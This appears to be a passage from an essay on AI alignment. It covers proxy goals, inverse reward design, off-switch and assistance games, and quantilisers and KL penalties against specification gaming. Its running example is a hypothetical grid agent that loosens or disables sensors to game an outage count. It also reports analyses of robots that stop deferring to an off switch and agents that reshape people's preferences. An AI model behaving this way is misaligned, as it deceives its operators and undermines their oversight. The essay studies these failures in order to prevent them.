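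Müller and Cannon's best point is about what would make a purely instrumental system dangerous. A Go program that considers only moves on the board is not a threat to anyone. To become one, it would have to look beyond the game and realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a system capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

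Müller and Cannon consider four ways to defend the supposition. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, or be able to but not do so. They might reflect without ever revising a goal, or revise it and then not act on the new one. Müller and Cannon think that human behaviour counts against all four. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect, because by definition it can think about whatever people can. He also rules out an AI that revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one, since an AI's goal is by definition what it acts towards. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, which may depend on its design. He defends only the claim that it would rarely change that goal, for the same reason that the grid agent keeps its count.

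He says "rarely" because there are exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paper-clip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paper clip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paper clips. Obeying produces more paper clips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Even then, it adopts the new goal because doing so serves the old one.

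Häggström answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. The Go machine can consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means the number of games it wins, the thought is false, all else being equal, and a highly intelligent system should reject it. If "utility" means the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine can accept the thought as true and carry on as before.

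This answer would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind would both discover and obey. Häggström doubts that there are, but he admits that he partly assumed there were none when he took a stable paper-clip goal to be possible. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, is less worried by this possibility. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it. Dung replies that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everybody into paper clips, these philosophers would say that it had not really made a moral judgement, but it would still have killed everybody.

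Moral insight would also not reliably prevent a system from pursuing a proxy literally. A grid agent that discovered and obeyed the moral truth might leave the thresholds alone because loosening them endangers the public, rather than because of what the engineers meant. It might then override the engineers whenever it thought morality required something else. Müller and Cannon allow that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was for the best.

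The human example is also weaker than it looks. Dung suggests that the human equivalents of a machine's final goal may be basic drives such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Häggström thinks that people try out different aims in life partly because they have no clear view of their final goals, if they have any. The argument against revision is about a system whose goal is already settled, so it applies less to one that is still working out its goal.

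### Goals that a system has to work out

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that any superintelligence with a moderately complex goal would be in that unsettled position. Even "maximise paper clips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

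This faces an old difficulty, which Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Learning requires a standard of correctness, but if the machine has a standard for correcting its final goal, that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is coherence. People who want to be happy gradually work out what happiness would be for them, adjusting their wishes and their beliefs about the world until they fit together. He thinks the demand for coherence is substantial enough to guide this process but too formal to be a goal itself.

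A coherent agent must also cooperate with its future selves, or it will keep undoing its own plans. Software can be copied and split, so Petersen thinks a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and any other agent that carried on its project. He argues that it would likewise see its designers as earlier participants in the project, work out why they wanted paper clips, and aim to make useful ones. Since the designers' goals are connected with other people's, the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen regards as close to ethical reasoning.

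If Petersen is right, capability does lead systems to avoid literal proxy targets, at least where goals are complex. But his step from a system's successors back to its designers is doubtful. A system has a reason to care what its successors will pursue, because they will affect how far it achieves its goal. Its predecessors' purposes do not affect this in the same way. They matter if the system treats them as evidence about how to complete its unfinished goal, but coherence alone does not require that. A machine that counted staples as paper clips because staples were cheap to make could be coherent. To get Petersen's result, somebody would have to design or train the machine to defer to its makers' intentions.

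Petersen himself gives only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also accepts that his argument would not apply to a machine with a simple goal that it did not need to learn, such as making as many clips as possible to an exact specification. Proxies are often goals of this kind, because designers choose measures such as outage counts and test scores that leave little to interpret.

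### When learning comes before the goal

The main objection to Bensinger and Bostrom is that they expected programmers to write the goal before the machine had learned anything. Bostrom pointed out that programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Companies that build language models first train a network to predict enormous quantities of human text, from which it learns a lot about what people mean, and only afterwards train it to behave as they want. By then the network already has a usable concept of happiness, which the companies can refer to in plain English.

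In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares values to faces to explain why the order matters. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, and so describe a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. But programs that learn from many photographs rarely produce a face without a nose, so Grace expects a system that learned human values from data to get them slightly wrong rather than miss a whole component.

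The comparison suits systems that imitate. A program that generates typical faces stays close to the photographs it learned from, but one that searches for the image a face detector rates highest might find something no one would recognise as a face. Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario involves a system of the second kind. Grace's point is therefore less reassuring the harder a system searches.

Grace also questions whether advanced systems would maximise anything. Maximising a utility function exactly takes more computation than any physical system could perform, and a system can tend towards a result without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep the house tidy without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. The reasoning about a fixed U would be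 a poor way to predict this robot's behaviour, because the robot has no U to protect.

These objections most weaken Bensinger's claim that understanding arrives too late, because programmers no longer have to define "friendly" from scratch before any machine understands the word. That changes the dispute about how hard human values are to specify, the subject of Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett does not say, however, that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand those values.

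Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring still holds. Developers still have to train a model to act on what it understands, and they usually train it on proxies such as human ratings, so the imperfect specification that Bensinger located in the seed's code is now in the training signal. If the company trains the grid agent on the outage count, and loosened thresholds earn a reward whenever nobody notices them, training may strengthen the agent's habit of loosening them even though it knows what the count is for.

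Current methods give some support to the idea that goals and ability can vary independently. Dung observes that reinforcement learning can make a system extremely good at earning almost any reward, even one as simple as a video game score. But nobody knows whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks from such arbitrary rewards. If it could not, the training that produced broad ability would also limit which goals the system could have. Dung adds that it is harder to say what counts as the final goal of a system trained in other ways.

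The argument therefore refutes the claim that understanding intent is enough to stop a system from pursuing its proxy literally, but it does not show that a capable system usually would. Whether it does depends on what training leads the system to act on and how close it comes to maximising a fixed score.

In his 2007 story, Yudkowsky allowed for one kind of safe genie, to which a person could say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". No machine at the time could make sense of that request. Language models now can, but their developers still have to make them act on it.

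## Making intent itself the target

The grid agent keeps pursuing its count because nothing it learns about the company can show it that the count is the wrong goal. A different design would make the company's wishes the goal and treat the count as a clue to them. The agent's final goal would still be fixed, at something like "do what these people want", but the agent would start out unsure what that involves. The engineer's email would change its view of what to aim for as well as its estimate of the risk of discovery. If the designers chose a bad target, the agent would start with a false belief about what the company wants, and it would have a reason to correct that belief.

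On this view, a system needs a model of intent because it has to infer its objective before pursuing it. Bensinger doubted that building such a machine would be any easier than programming in good values. But researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, have tried to work out the mathematics of such a machine.

### The stated target as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects Rob to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. Rob then comes across lava. Alice gave lava no penalty because she never thought of it, so a robot that maximises her function may drive straight into it.

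Their method has Rob work backwards from the function to what Alice wanted. People do something similar when they hear "some of the apples are red" and conclude that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Rob's inference has four steps:

1. Each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of grass it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the reward for a route is w·φ(ξ).
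2. Alice has true weights w\* that she can't write down. She writes proxy weights w̃ instead, with a particular training environment M̃ in mind.
3. Rob assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour she would truly like in that environment: P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃). Here φ̃ is the average features of the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. If it is zero, her choice tells Rob nothing.
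4. Rob uses Bayes' rule to turn this round and get a probability for each possible set of true weights:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the probability Rob gave w\* beforehand. Z(w\*) adds up the exponential term over every proxy Alice could have written, which stops Rob from favouring weights merely because they make all routes look good.

Alice's proxy enters the formula only through φ̃, the behaviour it produces in the environment she had in mind. That environment has no lava, so no proxy could have sent Rob across lava there. The lava weight therefore makes no difference to the calculation, and Rob learns nothing about lava from her function.

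For example, suppose each square of dirt is worth −1 point, and Rob thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10. A short route crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, while a long route crosses eight squares of dirt.

| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +10 | 18 | −8 |
| 0 (Alice's proxy) | −2 | −8 |
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −2 | −8 |

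A robot that takes the proxy literally chooses the short route. So does a robot that is unsure about lava but maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is the same as planning with the average reward function, so the uncertainty has no effect. They therefore make Rob cautious by having him compare the worst possible outcome on each route. It is −22 on the short route and −8 on the long one, so he takes the long one.

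Rob infers where he can't trust the proxy, and his caution keeps him out of the lava. He never learns what lava is or why Alice would mind. The same caution would keep him away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

In simulated grid worlds, the method worked on specification gaming as well as on overlooked hazards. In one test, Rob had two sensors that always agreed during training. He later met squares that one sensor identified as the target and the other as grass. A robot that took the proxy literally went to these squares, whereas Rob went to a target that both sensors identified. The researchers compare the two sensors to points and winning in the boat race. Both robots did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that knew only the familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Rob did worse because his inference had to use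 the classifier's terrain labels instead of the raw observations.

The grid agent could reason the same way. The engineers chose the outage count with a setting in mind where crews repair equipment and sensor thresholds stay fixed. In that setting, an agent that minimises outages behaves just like one that minimises recorded outages. The agent can't tell from the count which of the two the company wants, so a cautious agent will leave the thresholds alone.

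All this depends on assumptions about the designer. Rob assumes that Alice's proxy works reasonably well in the environment she had in mind, and that he knows which environment that was. If he wrongly believed that she had tested her function on maps with lava, he would take the missing penalty for lava as a sign that she didn't mind it. He also needs a prior that includes something close to her true objective. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, requires only that the robot can do Bayesian inference over the possible objectives, but inference cannot find an objective that the prior leaves out.

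The model also treats Alice's mistakes as random. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets her write a separate proxy for each environment, which is easier than finding one that works everywhere. The robot then combines the proxies, treating them as independent evidence about what she wants. But if Alice undervalues the same thing every time, the robot will take her repeated mistake as strong evidence that she doesn't care about it.

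### Why uncertainty gives a reason to ask

Rob gets one message from Alice and then has to manage alone. It would be safer if he could go back and ask her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act together over time. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot doesn't take on the person's desires, so if she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want some itself.

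Since both players do better if the robot knows what the person wants, she has a reason to teach and it has a reason to learn. In one example, the two make paper clips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items, then the robot can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a paper clip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paper clips. But a robot that watched her do this would learn only that she prefers paper clips, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and a robot that realises she is teaching it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The result is therefore better when the robot treats her actions as messages than when it assumes she is doing what is best for her at that moment.

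*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to oversight. A robot considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or propose it and let a person decide. In an example of Russell's, a robot assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, there is a 60 percent chance that she says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she says no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

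The general rule is that if U is the value of the action to the person, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of asking someone who approves the action exactly when U is at least zero. The right side is the value of acting now or switching off, whichever is better. Asking is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The original grid agent treated the company's power to reverse its changes as a risk to plan around. This robot would want to keep such a power in place, because a person who uses it well stops only actions that the robot would not want to take either.

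The result holds only if the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person's decisions reflect what they want. If the off switch were triggered at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected. If the robot were already certain, it would defer only to someone who never made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also show that the incentive to defer shrinks to nothing as the robot's uncertainty disappears. A capable system that learns quickly about its users could therefore lose its reason to consult them.

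*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small chance of miscommunication can be enough to make the robot stop asking. Suppose the robot is now 90 percent sure that Alice will like the hotel, and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40, while asking Alice and doing as she says is worth 40.5. Then suppose there is a small probability ε that her answer doesn't match her preference, perhaps because the robot mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is now worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε is more than about 1.2 percent, so the robot books without asking. At an error rate of 2 percent, it could still listen to Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

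Neth adds that some agents may not want the answer. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. This is a problem for designs like the lava-avoiding robot, whose safety comes from attending to the worst case. An agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to turn down free information. No real system can count on updating exactly, because that takes too much computation.

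The robot is right to overrule Alice if she has probably made a mistake, provided its prior beliefs about her are sensible. But designers make the robot uncertain because they can't write down a correct reward function, and Neth sees no reason to think a correct prior is any easier. With a bad prior, a robot might turn the sky permanently orange to stop climate change, confident that people would approve. Unlike a robot that pursues a literal target, it would be trying to do what people want, but the outcome would be the same.

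### What behaviour cannot reveal

These methods also assume that a system can work out what people want from what they do. Suppose the grid agent notices that a manager always puts off replacing old cables, which then fail in winter. Three different explanations fit everything she does. She may want reliable power but be bad at planning ahead, she may plan well but not care about winter outages, or she may want outages but plan so badly that she usually prevents them.

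In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour, biases and mistakes included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that ignores its input and always produces π. This holds even if the observer can already predict everything the person will do, so more observation doesn't help. What people say about their wishes is behaviour too, so an observer also needs assumptions about how far to believe it.

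When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the manager wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does at each moment, so every action is perfectly rational. Both are only slightly longer to write down than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a third kind of explanation, about as simple as the correct one, in which she wants the opposite of what we would say she wants and is bad at getting it.

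They also conjecture that the correct explanation is considerably more complex than the useless ones, because it must specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. Part of their evidence is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple theory of it.

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. The Berkeley methods make such assumptions. They treat Alice as a fairly good designer, or as someone who rarely makes serious mistakes, which rules out her wanting the opposite of what she seems to want.

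A wrong assumption can do more harm than admitting ignorance. If the agent assumes that people's mistakes are random, it will treat the manager's repeated delays as deliberate and conclude that she doesn't mind winter outages. Each further winter will make it more confident.

Designers may not need to write out a full theory of human error to avoid this. Human writing is full of remarks such as "I forgot" and "that isn't what she meant", and a language model that learns to predict them also learns much of how people distinguish wants from mistakes. This does not contradict the proof, because somebody still has to decide that the system should trust these judgements. But that assumption is much easier to write down than the strength of every bias.

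### Barnett and the missing objective

If language models share people's judgements about what matters, they might supply the objective that designers could never write. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares expected two hard problems. The first was to specify a function that rates any outcome about as accurately as an ordinary person could, and the second was to make an AI care about that function. Barnett thinks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had come close to solving the first, because people could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible verdict. He therefore thinks people could use a later model of the same kind as an adequate "human value function".

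People at MIRI replied that the main difficulty had always been the second problem. Soares has written that most of the challenge is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than deciding what to point it at. Barnett answers by citing Soares's 2017 talk about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also quotes a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who believed that would expect language understanding to arrive too late to help. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become this good at language so early.

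Much of the argument becomes clearer if one separates three things a system might do.

The optimiser might represent internally which outcomes people would welcome. Neither side of the debate doubted that a superintelligence would manage this, and language models do it while still well short of superintelligence.

People might be able to get a model to report its judgements. Barnett puts most weight on this, because a machine that understood human values could still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answered when asked, and its answers were mostly sensible. This is real progress on writing the objective, and it is useful even if the model does nothing but answer questions. The electricity company could show a language model the grid agent's plan to loosen the thresholds and ask whether the engineers would object. But developers train models to give answers that human raters like, so the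 model may report whatever sounds best to a rater. That is usually also its best judgement on ordinary questions, but it may not be on a plan that raters would misjudge.

Finally, the system might act on the judgements. Barnett said in a 2023 post that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about human values, but he goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts. There he accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally, as a person's would. Looking back on the 2023 post a year later, he added that language models usually do what users mean, so the old fear of machines that follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme was misguided when applied to them.

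Barnett is right about ordinary requests. Nobody who asks a language model to plan a cheap holiday expects it to suggest sleeping outdoors. But the loophole experiments by Choi and colleagues show that a model can handle requests sensibly and still behave differently when training has rewarded it for a score. Barnett's case is therefore strongest on getting a model to state its judgements about what people want. The company could now use a language model to get a decent description of what it wants, but it would still have to make the grid agent act on that description.

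### Choosing goals from learned concepts

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, proposed a way to take that step in his October 2023 essay *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*. He was responding to Mitchell's claim that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand why they had asked it to fix climate change. Herd agrees with Mitchell's critics that understanding a request is different from wanting to fulfil it. But he thinks they dismissed understanding too quickly because they expected an AI to improve suddenly and unpredictably. People would then have to set its goal before it learned anything, as in Bensinger's story of the seed. Neural networks have learned at a fairly predictable pace, at least below human level. Developers could therefore pause training once a network understood what people want but before it was dangerous, and make one of the network's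 own concepts its goal.

*Goals selected from learned knowledge*, a follow-up from January 2024, compares this to teaching an alien what "kindness" means. You could show it many examples of people helping each other, but it might learn a slightly different concept, such as charity. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it was thinking of kindness and tell it that this was the concept you meant. Reinforcement learning is like teaching by example, because it rewards good behaviour and leaves the system to form a goal that fits. Herd would rather find the right concept in the system and connect it directly to whatever drives the system's choices.

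He describes three plans of this kind:

- Steve Byrnes's plan is for systems in which one part models the world and another, the critic, rates how desirable things are. Developers get the system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, see which units become active, and strengthen their connections to the critic so that it rates the concept highly.
- John Wentworth's plan is for networks that have developed an internal search for ways to reach a goal. Developers find the search and point it at a different concept.
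- In the third plan, developers build an agent around a language model and write its goals in English. The model's understanding of the words fills in what the instructions leave out.

If one of these plans worked, the system's intent model would control its behaviour. Byrnes's plan would do this most directly, because it changes what the system values. The third plan is by far the easiest to carry out, but it works only if the system acts on a written goal as people mean it, which Barnett's critics doubt.

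Herd admits that the plans leave hard problems. Developers might pick the wrong concept, or one that works now but fails in new circumstances. A concept's meaning can also change if the network keeps learning. He therefore prefers a modest goal, such as "do what I mean, and check with me", to an ambitious one like human flourishing. A system with the modest goal needs a good model of a few people's intent rather than a complete account of human values, and those people can correct it when it misunderstands. This approach resembles an informal version of the assistance game, and it likewise depends on the system continuing to treat checking as worthwhile.

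### When a model of intent becomes a proxy

Whatever a system learns about intent will be slightly wrong, and a strong enough search can find the errors. Suppose the electricity company trains a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much its engineers would approve of a plan. The model is right about almost every plan, but one in a million is a disaster that it rates at 100, while the best of the good plans get 95. An agent that draws 100 plans at random and carries out the one with the highest rating has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disaster. If it uses the same model but draws ten million plans, the chance is over 99.99 percent.

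The approval model has become a new proxy, and the agent now pursues high ratings from it literally. It is a far better proxy than the outage count, since it will reject loosened thresholds and every other trick the engineers have thought of. Any trick that gets past it is likely to be one they have not thought of. The company can retrain the model on each failure, but only after discovering it.

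The same thing can happen to several proposals in this section. If people use a language model's verdicts as a value function and another system searches for the outcome with the best verdict, it may find one that merely reads well. In Byrnes's plan, the critic detects human flourishing by a pattern of activity in the network. A system that searched for whatever produced the strongest pattern could fail in the same way as Yudkowsky's smiley-face AI, though its detector would be much better. Herd has said that training a model on human ratings also selects a goal from what the model has learned, but a poorly specified one, roughly "do things people like in these contexts".

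In principle, an agent in an assistance game has no reason to exploit flaws in its approval model, because its goal is what the person wants and the model is only its best guess at that. If it learned that the model overrates a certain kind of plan, it would correct the model, whereas an agent whose goal was high ratings would use the flaw. But it still has to act on its best guess, so it will make the same mistake as the other agent if it doesn't notice the flaw in time, and it will never notice if its prior rules out what the person actually wants.

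Another difficulty arises if the agent can influence the people it is learning from. Neth mentions that a robot might have an incentive to change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Such an agent could make Alice's answers match its model of her wishes perfectly by changing Alice instead of the model.

The agent can reduce the danger by treating a very high rating for a very unusual plan the way Rob treats lava, and asking people before it goes ahead. This helps only if those people can judge the plan. Engineers can easily see what is wrong with loosening a threshold, but they may not know whether to approve a ten-year redesign of the whole grid proposed by a system that understands the grid better than they do.

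## Limiting how hard a system optimises

The approval model's rare errors became dangerous only when the agent searched through many plans. Designers could therefore limit the search instead of fixing the flawed proxy. A system built this way might avoid pursuing the proxy literally without any model of what its designers meant.

### Satisficers and quantilisers

The simplest limit is satisficing, which means accepting any action that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the highest-scoring one. Suppose the electricity company scores maintenance plans by giving more points for fewer recorded outages, and tells the grid agent to accept any plan that scores at least 60. The agent no longer has a reason to look for the plan that scores 100. But if that plan disables the sensors, the agent may still choose it, because it also clears the threshold and nothing rules it out. MIRI's *New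 paper* (2015), a summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, mentions another problem, which is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because a program that pushes the score as high as possible is a very good way to clear a threshold.

Taylor proposed a different design, the quantiliser. It starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that human engineers might draw up, weighted by how likely they are to choose each one. It ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random using the base weights. If q is 1, it imitates the engineers, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over all the plans they might choose.

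This design comes with a guarantee about harm. Let γ(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm it does.

1. The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. The quantiliser divides each of their probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and gives every other plan a probability of zero.
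2. Therefore Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every plan.
3. Multiplying by the harm and adding up gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so the limit is 10 times if q is 0.1 and 100 times if q is 0.01. The designers only need to know that the base distribution seldom causes harms, not what those harms are or which plans cause them.

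*When to use quantilization*, an essay on Taylor's results, explains why no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee could fail if a system raised any plan's probability above 1/q times its original value, because all the harm might lie in that plan. A system that stays within this cap scores best by making the highest-scoring plans as likely as the cap allows, as a quantiliser does.

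Suppose the base distribution has 1,000 equally likely plans. One disables the sensors. It scores 100, but its true value to the company is −1,000. Another 99 are good plans that score 70 and are worth 50. The other 900 are ordinary plans that score 20 and are worth 10.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of disabling the sensors | Average score | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like the engineers (q = 1) | 0.1% | 25.03 | 12.95 |
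| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1% | 70.3 | 39.5 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 10% | 73 | −55 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100 | −1,000 |

With q at 0.1, the agent chooses from the sensor plan and all 99 good plans, and does about three times as well as the engineers. Lowering q to 0.01 leaves only the sensor plan and nine good plans. The average score rises by less than three points, but the risk of choosing the sensor plan rises tenfold. A company that saw only the scores would think 0.01 was slightly better.

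Now suppose 20 of the plans are harmful, 99 are good and 881 are ordinary. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 keeps all 20 harmful plans and 80 good ones, for an average true value of −160. The guarantee still holds, since the expected harm has risen exactly tenfold, from 20 to 200. But the company can't tolerate ten times the harm its engineers were already causing. The right q depends on how common hidden harms are, and the company has to estimate this for harms it may never have thought of.

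*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes quantilisation as a compromise between imitating people and optimising the proxy. Carey tested it on altered versions of three standard tasks, including a pinball video game, in which the reward the agent saw differed from the true reward. In all three, the quantiliser earned more true reward than either an imitator or an ordinary reinforcement learner.

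### Where the knowledge of intent has gone

The engineers rarely disable the sensors because they know what the outage count is for. Their knowledge shapes the base distribution, so the quantiliser benefits from it without representing it. *when to use quantilization* gives the underlying assumption that people may forget to mention a failure when they write a reward function, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

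The engineers' intent does not guide a quantiliser that works from old maintenance records. If they asked for looser thresholds, it would choose the same plans as before until the records included crews who had loosened them.

This is a good counterexample to the claim that a system must understand intent to avoid pursuing a target literally. Someone could still reply that the understanding must exist somewhere, if only in the people whose conduct the system draws on. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) includes a quantiliser that doesn't rely on anyone's understanding of intent. Its agent explores a world in which the observed reward is false in a few states. It then picks a state at random from all those with a high observed reward, and stays there. Its only protection is that corrupt states are rare. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, and enough of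 the others offer high rewards, the agent loses at most about 6 percent of the reward it could have had.

Whether such actions are rare depends on how one counts. In another example from the same paper, one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a single corrupt state. An agent that picks an action at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that picks between the two states at random has an even chance of avoiding it. The grid agent could face a similar problem, because there may be thousands of commands that disable a sensor and only a few that get a cable repaired. If the base distribution gave every command equal weight, sabotage would be common. Human conduct is a useful base distribution partly because it gives sabotage little weight, however many ways there are to do it.

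Old records are not much help in a situation the engineers have never faced. The agent then has to predict what they would do, and a model that predicts this well may have to represent what they are trying to achieve. The case for doing without an intent model is therefore strongest for routine work.

### Penalties for departing from a base policy

Developers of language models use a softer limit. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers start with a base policy, usually the model as it was before the current round of training, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy π departs from the base policy π₀. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

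KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

This is zero if the policies are identical, and large if the new one often does things that the base policy rarely does. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The system maximises its expected reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps it closer to the base policy. Setting the derivative of this objective to zero gives the best policy, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows in an appendix:

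π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β)

Each action's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward R(a), so an action that the base policy never takes still has zero probability. But the factor has no fixed cap like the quantiliser's 1/q, so a very high reward can make a rare action common.

In the grid example with one harmful plan, setting β to 50 raises the chance of disabling the sensors from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and the average true value is 14.9. If β is 10, the chance is 16 percent and the average is about −120. No setting gives an average much above 15, whereas the quantiliser reached 39.5. Any penalty weak enough to make the good plans more likely raises the chance of the sensor plan by a larger factor, because that plan scores 30 points higher. If the sensor plan scored 70 like the good ones, a weak penalty would do as well as the quantiliser.

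Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out when staying close to a base policy guarantees an improvement. They count a measure as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true objective across the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking, in their definition, is when optimising the proxy leaves the true objective lower than the base policy did. If the correlation is r, then

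(gain in true value)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true value and the proxy under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures departure from the base policy, and for a quantiliser it equals 1/q − 1.

The correlation in the first grid example is only about 0.2, but the formula still guarantees that a quantiliser with q at 0.1 will beat the engineers by at least 9 points. The actual margin is about 27 points. If q is 0.01, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. In the version with 20 harmful plans, the correlation is negative, so by this definition the score was never a proxy for what the company wanted.

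The company needs to know r to use the formula. It could ask its engineers to judge the true value of a sample of their usual plans, but a sample of 100 has about a 90 percent chance of missing the sensor plan. If it does, the company would estimate r as 1, because score and true value are perfectly correlated among the other plans. The formula would then give a penalty of zero, even though a strong search can find harms too rare to appear in the sample.

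Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the penalty's effect depends on what it compares. Developers usually penalise differences in actions, but small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time acted much like the base policy, yet the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried penalising differences in how often the system reaches each situation. Higher numbers in the table are better.

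| Simulated task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on situations | Trained on the true objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Diabetes treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
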